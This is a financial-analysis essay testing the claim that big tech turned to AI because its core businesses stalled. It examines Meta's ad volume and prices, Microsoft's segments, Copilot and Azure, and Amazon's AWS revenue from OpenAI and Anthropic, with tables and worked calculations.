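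Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after six weeks, and Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of those people used it on a typical day. He said shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. If 2.5 million people each made one such purchase a month and Meta kept 5 percent, it would earn $75 million a quarter, about 0.1 percent of its revenue. Zuckerberg hopes Muse will use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and become highly profitable within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

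The two kinds of AI are becoming harder to tell apart. Meta now uses a large language model to identify the topic and tone of every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels, and its ranking systems can use the results. It has started using its Muse models for similar work. More than 9 million small businesses use its generative tools to make advertisements. So some of the money Meta spends on generative AI improves its existing product. This weakens Zitron's claim that Meta turned to AI because it had run out of ideas for its existing business, but it doesn't show that Meta needs models as large as the ones it is building.

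### More advertisements and higher prices

Meta's figures for advertisements show where the growth came from.

| | Advertisements shown | Average price | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | +10% | +24% | +37% |
| 2022 | +18% | −16% | −1% |
| 2023 | +28% | −9% | +16% |
| 2024 | +11% | +10% | +22% |
| 2025 | +12% | +9% | +22% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +26% |

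In the third quarter of 2026, multiplying the growth in advertising volume and average price gives 1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254, close to the reported rise of 26 percent. The recovery began with higher volume, as Meta reported for 2023, and rising prices contributed more later. Some of the price growth reversed earlier declines. Multiplying the yearly changes shows that the average advertisement in 2025 was still about 8 percent cheaper than in 2021, and the increases in 2026 have brought the price back to roughly its 2021 level.

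Some of the rise may also come from ads that lead to more sales. Li cited better ad performance among the reasons for higher prices in the second quarter, along with a stronger economy than a year earlier and a favorable exchange rate.

Zitron has a better case on *ad load*, the amount of advertising people see alongside other posts. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of ads Meta showed rose by about 88 percent, while the number of people using at least one of its apps each day rose by about 27 percent. The average user therefore saw nearly 50 percent more ads. The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when the number of daily users rose by 3 percent and the number of ads per user rose by about 7 percent.

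Some of the extra advertisements came from people using Meta's apps more. Li said that time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10 percent in the second quarter, and that time spent on Facebook video grew by 9 percent. People who scroll for longer see more advertisements even if Meta doesn't place them closer together. But Li also named changes in ad load as a cause, and Meta has been adding advertisements to Threads and WhatsApp, which used to have few or none. Meta doesn't publish the number of advertisements it shows per minute of use, which would separate the two effects. Zitron is probably right that Meta shows people more advertising to make its numbers grow. Meta can't keep adding advertisements forever, but there's no sign yet that they are driving users away.

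A worse problem is that scammers pay for some of the advertisements. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, including a projection that about 10 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta barred advertisers only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which was meant to discourage them but also brought in money. Reuters also reported that the team vetting suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue.

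Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10 percent estimate rough and said it was too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, but he did not give Reuters a corrected figure. He denied that 0.15 percent was a hard limit and said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

Even if the $16 billion is right, it can't explain Meta's recovery. On the assumption least favorable to Meta, that it earned nothing from scams in 2022 and the full $16 billion in 2024, the rest of its revenue would still have grown from $116.6 billion to $148.5 billion, or about 13 percent a year. The reports are stronger evidence for the Rot Economy, since they describe a company weighing user safety against revenue. They also show that part of Meta's revenue is at risk if regulators force it to act.

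### Where the money comes from

Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Its free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion. Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion in the same quarter, so Meta could probably have avoided negative free cash flow by ending its work on headsets.

Meta's old business brought in more cash than before. Operating cash flow rose by 9 percent in the quarter, and by 22 percent to $96.9 billion over the first nine months. Capital expenditure rose by 71 percent over the same period and equaled 89 percent of operating cash flow. As at Alphabet, the strain on cash comes from how fast the company is building, and most of the spending has yet to be deducted from profit. Depreciation in the second quarter was $6.4 billion, about a fifth of capital expenditure.

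Meta has changed how it pays for this spending. It bought back $44.8 billion of its own shares in 2021 and $27.9 billion in 2022, when its revenue fell, but none in the last quarter of 2025 or the first half of 2026. Its long-term debt rose from zero at the end of 2021 to $58.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to Meta (2026), and to $83.7 billion by June 2026. Meta has also brought in the investment company BlackRock to help build a data centre in El Paso, Texas, and Gerut reports that Meta plans to create a new class of stock.

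Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital expenditure in 2026 and says high spending will continue. It had $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, slightly more than its long-term debt. The New Mexico penalty, if it is upheld on appeal, would take more than a quarter of the cash and securities.

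## Microsoft: cloud growth beside shrinking Windows sales

Microsoft's revenue has grown by at least 15 percent in every fiscal year since 2023, although sales of its best-known old product, Windows, are falling. Its fiscal years run from July to June, so fiscal 2026 ended in June 2026. The fiscal figures below come from the company's annual results, and the calendar figures from 2023 to mid-2026 are Luu's.

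| $ billion | Fiscal year: revenue | Growth | Fiscal year: operating income | Growth | Calendar year: revenue | Calendar year: operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 198 | 18% | 83 | 19% | 204 | 83 |
| 2023 | 212 | 7% | 89 | 6% | 228 | 101 |
| 2024 | 245 | 16% | 109 | 24% | 262 | 118 |
| 2025 | 282 | 15% | 129 | 17% | 305 | 143 |
| 2026 | 331 | 18% | 155 | 21% | 265 (nine months) | 125 (nine months) |

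Microsoft's weak year was fiscal 2023. Between October and December 2022, its revenue grew only 2 percent, and sales of Windows to computer makers fell 39 percent after the pandemic boom in laptops. Azure was still growing fast, but its growth rate had fallen from 46 percent to 31 percent in a year. In January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and, five days later, a large new investment in OpenAI.

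That sequence fits Zitron's account well, but the slump can't explain two earlier AI decisions. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, just after a fiscal year in which revenue grew by 14 percent. It released a preview of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, in June 2021, when quarterly revenue was growing by 21 percent. The slump may have made Microsoft keener to invest again in 2023, though the success of ChatGPT two months earlier would have done so too.

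Microsoft's capital expenditure, including some leased data centres, rose from $6.8 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly spending first passed $10 billion in the spring of 2023, when revenue was growing by 8 percent, and revenue has grown by more than 10 percent in every quarter since.

### The third quarter of 2026

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results cover July to September 2026. The dollar figure for Azure comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

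| | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|
| Azure ($33.2 billion) | 48% |
| Microsoft 365 for businesses, cloud subscriptions | 17% |
| Microsoft 365 for consumers, cloud subscriptions | 17% |
| Search and advertising, after payments to partners | 12% |
| Xbox content and services | −2% |
| Windows sales to computer makers, and devices | −22% |
| Whole company ($92.3 billion) | 19% |

Operating income rose by 21 percent to $45.9 billion. Azure brought in about $10.8 billion more than a year earlier, nearly three-quarters of the company's revenue growth. Revenue from everything else grew by about 7 percent, below Zitron's double-digit threshold. Whether Microsoft's old business is growing fast enough for its investors therefore depends heavily on whether Azure counts as part of it.

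### How much of the Windows fall comes from Windows 10

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Many people and companies replaced old computers shortly before that, so the third quarter of 2025 was unusually good. Revenue from Windows and devices rose by 6 percent in that quarter, according to Microsoft. Over two years the change is:

1.06 × 0.78 = 0.83

Revenue was therefore about 17 percent lower than in the third quarter of 2024. If it would otherwise have been flat in 2025, the unusually high 2025 figure explains only about 5 of the 22 percentage points of the decline. The deadline also moved some sales from 2026 to 2025, which is harder to measure, because someone who bought a laptop in September 2025 to get Windows 11 doesn't need another one a year later.

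Other causes have little to do with Windows 10. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nadella blamed weak demand on higher computer prices, which rose with the cost of memory and storage. Computer makers had also stocked up in the spring because they expected parts to get more expensive. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that they ran down some of that stock in the third quarter, though inventories were still high. On its July call, Microsoft (2026) forecast a fall in the high teens of percent for all of fiscal 2027, so it didn't expect the decline to end once the Windows 10 comparison had passed.

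Windows stopped driving Microsoft's growth long before generative AI. The Windows division brought in $18.5 billion in fiscal 2010, about 30 percent of the company's revenue. In fiscal 2025, Windows and devices brought in $17.3 billion, or 6 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Microsoft now counts some Windows sales to businesses with its office software. Even so, revenue that stays roughly flat for 15 years has shrunk after inflation. Zitron's description of a dying product would be hard to dispute if Microsoft sold only Windows, but the company found replacements in the 2010s, when it moved Office to subscriptions and built Azure.

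Xbox content and services revenue also fell, by 10 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 2 percent in the third. According to 陆, sales of other companies' games and of Game Pass subscriptions declined in the third quarter. Nadella said in July that he expected Xbox to grow again in fiscal 2027.

### Microsoft 365: fewer new seats, more money from each

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and the Teams meeting software. Businesses pay per *seat*, which is one subscription for one employee. Dividing revenue growth by seat growth shows how much more Microsoft earns from each seat. The table covers July to September of each year and excludes the effect of exchange rates.

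| | Revenue growth | Seat growth | Implied growth in revenue per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 2023 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| 2024 | 16% | 8% | 7% |
| 2025 | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| 2026 | 18% | 5% | 12% |

Microsoft changed the definition of this business slightly in 2024. Contract timing also added about one point to the 2025 revenue figure, which makes the latest acceleration look a little smaller than it was. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) describes seat growth as slowing from 7 percent to 5, but Microsoft reported 6 percent for the previous quarter, so the slowdown was more gradual.

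The table is the best evidence in Microsoft's accounts for Zitron's theory. Seat growth was already slowing in 2022, probably because most office workers in rich countries already had a subscription, and each year since, Microsoft has relied more on revenue per seat. At Google, by contrast, most of the recent growth in search revenue came from extra clicks.

Revenue per seat rises when Microsoft raises prices, but also when a company moves its staff from a basic package to a premium one or adds an AI assistant. Microsoft attributed the increase in the June quarter to its premium products, including Copilot and E5, a package with extra security. New seats have mostly gone to small businesses and to frontline staff such as shop workers, whose cheaper versions lower the average. So revenue from the typical existing seat has probably risen by more than the table shows.

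Microsoft is still adding 5 percent more seats a year and earning more from each, so this business isn't failing. But it is running out of new customers, and Microsoft can keep up the pace only if existing customers spend more. That gives the company a strong reason to want something new to sell them.

### Copilot in the subscription

*Copilot* is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. In January 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its American consumer subscriptions and raised the monthly price from $6.99 to $9.99 for one person and from $9.99 to $12.99 for a family. Subscribers got Copilot unless they switched to a "Classic" plan without it.

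The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over a similar change in October 2025. The annual price for one person in Australia had risen 45 percent, from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Customers could have kept their old features at the old price by choosing the Classic plan, but according to the regulator they could find it only by starting to cancel. In November 2025 Microsoft apologised for not being clearer and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the cheaper plan.

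The price rise increased consumer revenue. VectorShift's *2026 q1 summary* gives revenue growth of 26 percent in the third quarter of 2025, with 7 percent more subscriptions, so each subscription brought in about 18 percent more. Revenue growth slowed to 17 percent a year later. Microsoft had predicted a slowdown because the year-earlier figures would already include the price rise.

Subscribers didn't leave in large numbers, but that is weak evidence that they wanted Copilot. Many subscriptions renew automatically, and a family with years of photographs in Microsoft's online storage may pay an extra $3 a month to avoid moving them.

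Businesses have more choice about Copilot because Microsoft sells it to them as a separate product. Sales to large companies began in November 2023, at a list price of $30 per employee per month. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that the number of paid users grew from 20 million to 30 million in the three months to June 2026. Some customers have bought it for most of their staff. Microsoft named NHS England, which is rolling it out to 505,000 people, and HSBC, which committed to 200,000 seats.

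But Microsoft has more than 450 million business seats, so fewer than 7 percent of them had a paid Copilot after more than two and a half years. At full list price, those 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about 3 percent of Microsoft's revenue, but large customers usually negotiate discounts.

Microsoft is also finding ways to sell AI to businesses that haven't asked for it separately:

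- It announced in December 2025 that the main business packages would cost more from July 2026, and pointed to added AI and security features as part of the justification. The widely used E3 package was to go from $36 to $39 per employee per month.
- A new package called E7 combines Copilot with E5 and tools for managing AI agents. It had sold millions of seats by October.
- From 1 December 2026, small businesses with Copilot will by default pay for some AI features according to use, up to a limit, as Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, explains. The firms that resell the licences can turn this off by setting the limit to zero.

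E7 makes the seat count harder to interpret, because a company may buy the package mainly for its security tools. Usage figures would help. In October Nadella said daily Copilot users had increased by nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft did not publish the number of users or a new count of paid seats.

Zitron claims that Microsoft pushes AI on its customers to create growth. It does push AI on consumers, and the claim about growth is true on a small scale. Consumer subscriptions brought in $7.4 billion in fiscal 2025, so even 25% growth would have added less than $2 billion in fiscal 2026, when Microsoft's total revenue grew by about $50 billion. In the business market, Microsoft has a strong incentive to push Copilot, but most customers have so far refused it.

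### Two segments instead of three

From 2015 until the summer of 2026, Microsoft divided its results into three segments. These were their last results, for April to June 2026:

| | Main products | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth | Operating margin | Growth in operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and Business Processes | Office software, LinkedIn | 37.8 | 14% | 58% | 15% |
| Intelligent Cloud | Azure, server software | 39.3 | 32% | 41% | 31% |
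| More Personal Computing | Windows, Xbox, search | 12.9 | −4% | 21% | −14% |

Outsiders could use the first row as a rough measure of the old office business's profit. The segment's costs included running Copilot and a share of Microsoft's AI research, yet its profit still grew slightly faster than its revenue. This is good evidence that the office business is healthy, though the segment's revenue also includes Copilot's.

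Microsoft has now merged the first two segments into one called Agents and Infra, and put Windows, Xbox, devices, search and advertising into another called Devices and Consumer. 财联社's *微软十余年来首次大改财报结构* (2026) quotes Nadella's explanation that AI is blurring the boundaries between products. That is partly true, since Copilot runs on the same computers as Azure.

But the new structure could also hide a fall in Office profit. Suppose the office segment earned $22 billion one quarter and the cloud segment $16 billion, roughly as they did in the spring. If office profit then fell by 10 percent and cloud profit rose by 40 percent, the combined segment would report growth of 11 percent. Investors would see healthy growth just as Microsoft's most profitable old business had started to decline. Microsoft still publishes growth in Microsoft 365 revenue, so investors would see a fall in sales, but they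 might not see a fall in profit.

The change also makes the consumer side look better. In July Microsoft forecast third-quarter revenue of $12.2 billion to $12.7 billion for More Personal Computing, which would have been a drop of 8 to 12 percent. The equivalent forecast for Devices and Consumer was $14.7 billion to $15.2 billion, a drop of about 5 to 8 percent. The difference probably comes mostly from LinkedIn, because *微软财报大变革* reports that Microsoft moved much of LinkedIn's growing business into search and advertising. The segment shrank by 3 percent.

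Microsoft now publishes Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, where it used to give only a growth rate. It has also narrowed its definition of Azure, removing GitHub's cloud services, an AI security assistant and healthcare products, among other products (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*). Under the new definition, Azure's revenue was $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026. That is 36 percent more than the $75 billion Microsoft announced for fiscal 2025, but the comparison understates growth because the earlier figure includes the products since removed. Microsoft's own like-for-like growth figure was 41 percent.

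### Is Azure an old product or an AI product?

Azure was already a big business before the AI boom. It opened to customers in 2010. According to a document from the US government's 2023 lawsuit over Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, Azure's revenue was $34 billion in fiscal 2022. That was 17 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and Azure and related services grew by 45 percent that year.

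Leaving Azure out of Microsoft's core business would also be misleading, because customers who move their server software to Azure would count as lost even though they still pay Microsoft. Companies used to buy this software and run it on their own machines, but many now rent it on Azure. Microsoft reported flat sales of the traditional version in the June quarter and expected them to fall as customers moved.

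Much of what Azure sells today, however, is new. Microsoft sells computing for AI models under the established Azure name, which can make the old business look stronger than it is. This is roughly the opposite of what IBM did when it moved old products under a new label, which made its new businesses look larger.

For a while Microsoft published enough to separate the two. From 2023 it reported how many percentage points of Azure's growth came from AI:

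| | Azure growth | Points from AI | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2023 | 29% | 3 | 26 |
| July to September 2024 | 33% | 12 | 21 |
| January to March 2025 | 33% | 16 | 17 |

Without AI, Azure would still have grown quickly in early 2025, but its growth would have been slowing. Microsoft's split between AI and non-AI growth is imperfect, because AI companies also rent ordinary storage and processors, which count as non-AI. Microsoft stopped publishing the split in mid-2025, before Azure's growth reached 48 percent, so outsiders can't tell how fast the non-AI part is growing today.

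The best substitute is Microsoft's revenue from one customer, OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts it at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than Windows and devices brought in. That includes a share of OpenAI's own revenue as well as payments for computing. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) reports $24.1 billion for fiscal 2026. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70 percent, which would make Microsoft's total AI revenue for the year about $34 billion, a tenth of the company's revenue.

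Even if all of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI came through Azure, the rest of Azure would have brought in about $23 billion in the third quarter. A year earlier, all of Azure, including OpenAI, brought in about $22 billion. So Azure's other customers are spending more, though this calculation gives only the minimum increase.

In November 2025, Zitron published leaked documents implying that OpenAI paid about $3.65 billion to run its models on Azure in the third quarter of that year. If that is right, Microsoft's total revenue excluding OpenAI grew by at least 11 percent over the following year. The rate could be as high as about 15 percent, because OpenAI also made other payments to Microsoft in 2025.

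| What counts as the old business | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 92.3 | 19% |
| Everything except revenue from OpenAI | 82.3 | 11–15% |
| Agents and Infra without Azure | 43.6 | 11% |
| Everything except Azure | 59.1 | 7% |
| Devices and Consumer | 15.5 | −3% |

The second row is the fairest measure of the core. It keeps the cloud business that Microsoft had before 2023 and removes the largest customer that the AI boom created. It still overstates the core somewhat, since it includes revenue from other AI companies and from Copilot. On that measure the core is growing by more than 10 percent a year, so Microsoft doesn't yet have the problem Zitron describes. If Azure is excluded entirely, it is reasonable to say that the rest of Microsoft has become a slow-growing business, but at 7 percent it is probably still growing faster than prices.

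In October Nadella criticized relying on a few AI customers, saying that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" was "not a business". He contrasted this with Microsoft's broad base of corporate clients. But OpenAI had just supplied a ninth of Microsoft's quarterly revenue, and it accounts for a large part of the company's $677 billion backlog.

### Paying for the data centres

Microsoft is funding its expansion more comfortably than Alphabet or Meta. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Microsoft's operating cash flow rose to $58.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $45.1 billion a year earlier. The company paid $39.4 billion in cash for buildings and equipment, more than twice as much as the year before. That left free cash flow of about $18.6 billion, of which Microsoft returned $10.2 billion to shareholders. The company expects free cash flow to stay positive through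 fiscal 2027.

Leases make the comparison with other companies less exact. Microsoft's capital expenditure of $45.2 billion includes data centres acquired through *finance leases*, which accountants treat much like purchases, but not those on *operating leases*, which they treat more like ordinary rent. In July Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centres will last from 15 years to 25. More of its future leases will therefore count as operating leases, so published capital expenditure will be lower even though Microsoft is building just as much. The company lowered its forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion for this reason, and in October to about $170 billion.

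A longer working life also reduces the yearly depreciation on a building. Spreading the cost of a $1.5 billion data centre shell over 25 years instead of 15 cuts the annual charge from $100 million to $60 million. Microsoft expects little effect on profit in fiscal 2027, partly because most of its spending goes on chips, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

Microsoft has also been cutting staff. It had 2 percent fewer employees in June 2026 than a year earlier, and in October it offered buyouts to about 60,000 people, 27 percent of its workforce. Herrera reports that Microsoft expected fewer than a tenth of them to accept. But lower staff costs explain little of the company's recent profit growth. Operating expenses, which include most salaries outside the data centres, rose by 10 percent in the June quarter, and operating income grew because revenue rose faster.

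## Amazon, and the cloud revenue that comes from AI companies

Growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, fell from 40 percent at the end of 2021 to 12 percent in mid-2023, before the company's heavy spending on AI began. Amazon's results show how that compares with the rest of the company:

| Revenue growth | Retail | Advertising | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17% | 58% | 37% |
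| 2022 | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| 2023 | 10% | 24% | 13% |
| 2024 | 8% | 20% | 19% |
| 2025 | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| Q3 2026 | 5% | 11% | 39% |

Retail here means everything except advertising and AWS, so it includes Prime subscriptions and the fees that other sellers pay.

The retail figure for the third quarter of 2026 is misleadingly low. Amazon held Prime Day, its big annual sale, in the second quarter in most large countries that year, but entirely in the third quarter in 2025 (Amazon, 2026). The company says that without this shift, its total growth would have been about 4 percentage points higher than the reported 12 percent. The first nine months of both years include the sale, so comparing them avoids this distortion. Between those periods, retail and advertising together grew by nearly 12 percent, or about 11 percent without currency effects.

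Similarweb estimates that browser visits to Amazon.com fell by about 12 percent between 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, Amazon's retail revenue grew by 26 percent and its advertising revenue by 80 percent. Amazon was getting more money out of each visit, as Zitron argues in his fourth step, but the growth in retail revenue shows that its retail business wasn't dying.

AI may be helping Amazon's retail business a little. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) cites a claim by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, that customers who use Rufus, its AI shopping assistant, are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase. Someone who asks Rufus which kettle to buy probably already wants a kettle, so the effect of Rufus itself on purchases could be much smaller.

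### The cloud slowdown and the spending that followed

From autumn 2022, Amazon told investors that AWS customers were trying to cut their bills because the economy had worsened. In April 2023, Jassy told shareholders that AWS was helping customers do this, accepting lower revenue in the short run to keep them longer.

That explanation is plausible, though a company would prefer it to admitting that customers were leaving. Customers who rent computers can switch some off when money is short. Azure slowed in the same months, so customers weren't simply moving from Amazon to Microsoft, though Azure was still growing faster. AWS was growing by more than 10 percent even at its slowest.

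Amazon had more trouble with profit than with sales. Its operating income halved in 2022, when AWS earned $22.8 billion and the rest of the company lost $10.6 billion. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, and fuel and wages had become more expensive.

| $ billion | Operating income | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.9 | 46.3 | 55.4 | −9.1 |
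| 2022 | 12.2 | 46.8 | 58.3 | −11.6 |
| 2023 | 36.9 | 84.9 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| 2024 | 68.6 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| 2025 | 80.0 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| Year to September 2026 | 104.5 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon first responded by announcing 27,000 job cuts between late 2022 and March 2023 and reducing its capital expenditure in 2023. In September 2023, when AWS was growing by 12 percent, it announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The timing of that investment fits Zitron's claim, but the timing of Amazon's far larger spending on data centres fits it less well. Capital expenditure rose by 61 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025, when AWS was growing faster, by 17 to 24 percent.

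The 2024 figures don't support one reply Zitron could make, that AWS's growth recovered because Amazon funded Anthropic, an AWS customer. In August of that year, Zitron wrote that Anthropic was expected to burn $2.7 billion in 2024. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it on AWS, the rest of AWS's revenue would still have grown by about 16 percent, up from 13 percent the year before.

In the same essay he compared Amazon's $30.5 billion of capital expenditure in the first half of 2024 with a profit of $13.5 billion, which was for only one quarter. Amazon earned $23.9 billion over the full six months, and its operating cash flow of about $44 billion covered the spending.

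Amazon's operating cash flow no longer covers its capital expenditure, which was 125 percent of operating cash flow in the year to September 2026, a higher share than at Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 and that its shares fell 7 percent after the results. Jassy told investors that AWS would grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years. Operating cash flow rose by 29 percent, but free cash flow is negative because of construction, as it was in 2021 and 2022, when Amazon was building warehouses and delivery depots as well as data centres.

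Amazon's operating income in the third quarter rose by 61 percent to $28.1 billion. That overstates the improvement, because a year earlier Amazon had recorded charges of $2.5 billion for a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission and $1.8 billion for severance pay. Without those charges, the rise is about 29 percent. AWS supplied 63 percent of the operating income.

AWS revenue growth returned to 20 percent in the third quarter of 2025, its best rate since 2022 according to Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022* (2025). It then rose to 24, 28, 37 and 39 percent over the next four quarters. Some of that growth may have come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were growing very quickly by then. Both rent computers from Amazon, which has invested in them. Azure and Google Cloud may also owe some of their growth to AI companies.

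### How an investment comes back as revenue

Pantry, the invented recipe website, can show how such an arrangement appears in a company's accounts. Suppose Pantry buys a tenth of Ladle, an AI start-up, for $10 million. Ladle agrees to rent servers from Pantry for $10 million a year. To meet the order, Pantry buys $16 million of servers that it expects to last four years, and it spends $3 million a year on electricity and staff to run them. Later in the year, other investors buy Ladle shares at three times the price Pantry paid.

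| $ million, before tax | Revenue | Operating income | Profit before tax | Free cash flow | Cash in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry buys its stake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Pantry buys servers | 0 | −4 | −4 | −16 | −16 |
| Ladle pays its rent | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Pantry runs the servers | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Ladle's share price triples | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the year | +10 | +3 | +23 | −9 | −19 |

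Pantry accurately reports $10 million of new revenue and $23 million of extra profit in a year when the arrangement cost it $19 million in cash. Free cash flow looks the worst of the published measures, but it still leaves out the $10 million Pantry paid for its stake.

Whether the revenue is circular depends on where Ladle got the money. If Ladle had no other income, Pantry's own investment paid the rent. If Ladle also took $12 million from restaurants that use its software, it could have paid the rent without Pantry's help, and Pantry has a real customer in which it also owns shares. If Ladle has few sales but has raised $50 million from other investors, the rent isn't circular, because outside money pays it, but it will stop when those investors stop funding Ladle.

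If Ladle fails, Pantry loses $10 million of yearly revenue and at the same time writes off a stake it had valued at $30 million. It still has the servers and must find someone else to rent them.

### Revenue and backlog from OpenAI and Anthropic

None of the three cloud companies publishes a full account of what it earns from both AI companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, provides part of the missing information by listing minimum payments to each of them. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers.

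| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's minimum payments ($ billion) | 110.0 | 121.3 | 44.9 |
| Share of the company's September backlog | 19% | 21% | 7% |
| Average per year ($ billion) | 11.0 | 16.5 | 6.7 |
| Yearly average as a share of current cloud revenue | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together, estimated share of backlog in mid-2026 | 51% | 43% | 49% |

The fourth row compares the yearly average with the annualized third-quarter revenue of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. The bottom row is an outside estimate by an analyst writing as Groundbreaker, quoted in the blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026). The estimate agrees well with Microsoft's statement in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its backlog, given that Anthropic had promised Microsoft a further $30 billion.

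The estimate for Google is less certain. An earlier press report put Anthropic's contract with Google at $200 billion, well above the minimum in the filing, though Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more computing on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. It leaves that sum out of its table of commitments, and Google is only one of the suppliers that would share it.

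These companies account for a much smaller share of current revenue than of the backlog, because most of the promised computing capacity hasn't been built yet. OpenAI supplied 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter, and at most 30 percent of Azure's.

The figures for Amazon are all indirect. S&P Global says AWS's Trainium chips bring in several billion dollars a year, largely because of Anthropic. Zitron attributes 80 percent of Amazon's AI revenue to Anthropic. That revenue was running at $15 billion a year, so Anthropic's share would have been $12 billion, or only about 8 percent of AWS revenue in early 2026.

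Anthropic's filing allows a rough check on that. Its total bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, spread across several suppliers. Even if Amazon had received all of it, and nothing from Anthropic a year before, the rest of AWS would still have grown by 9 percent. If Amazon received half, the rest grew by at least 24 percent.

The same calculation works for Amazon and Google combined, since Anthropic can pay each dollar to only one of them. AWS and Google Cloud had combined revenue of $76.7 billion in the third quarter, up 59 percent. Subtracting Anthropic's entire bill leaves growth of about 39 percent.

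That could be too generous for two reasons. OpenAI also rents from cloud companies other than Microsoft, and the total still includes those payments. And if Google sold TPU systems outright to one of Anthropic's suppliers, Google would book the revenue at once, while Anthropic's costs would be spread over years. So AI companies account for a good part of the recent acceleration, but the underlying growth was solid.

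Some of that growth depends on the AI boom in other ways. Amazon's list of new third-quarter AWS agreements includes Meta and Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Meta pays AWS out of its advertising income, so its payments aren't circular revenue, but they would shrink if Meta lost interest in AI.

### How much of the bill the AI companies can pay themselves

In the same August 2024 essay, Zitron called OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "big tech's welfare recipients", dependent on cloud credits from their investors. That was a fair description of Anthropic until recently. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, these costs were 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue.

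Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second. Computing and infrastructure costs equaled 58 percent of revenue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Revenue still covered about 97 percent of third-quarter operating costs.

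Anthropic's cash balance supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. If those figures are right, it has used a net total of only about $10 billion of investors' money since it was founded. This is approximate, because early payments from customers and unpaid bills also affect the cash balance. But Anthropic hasn't spent most of the money that Amazon and Google recently put in, so that money can't have come back to them as rent.

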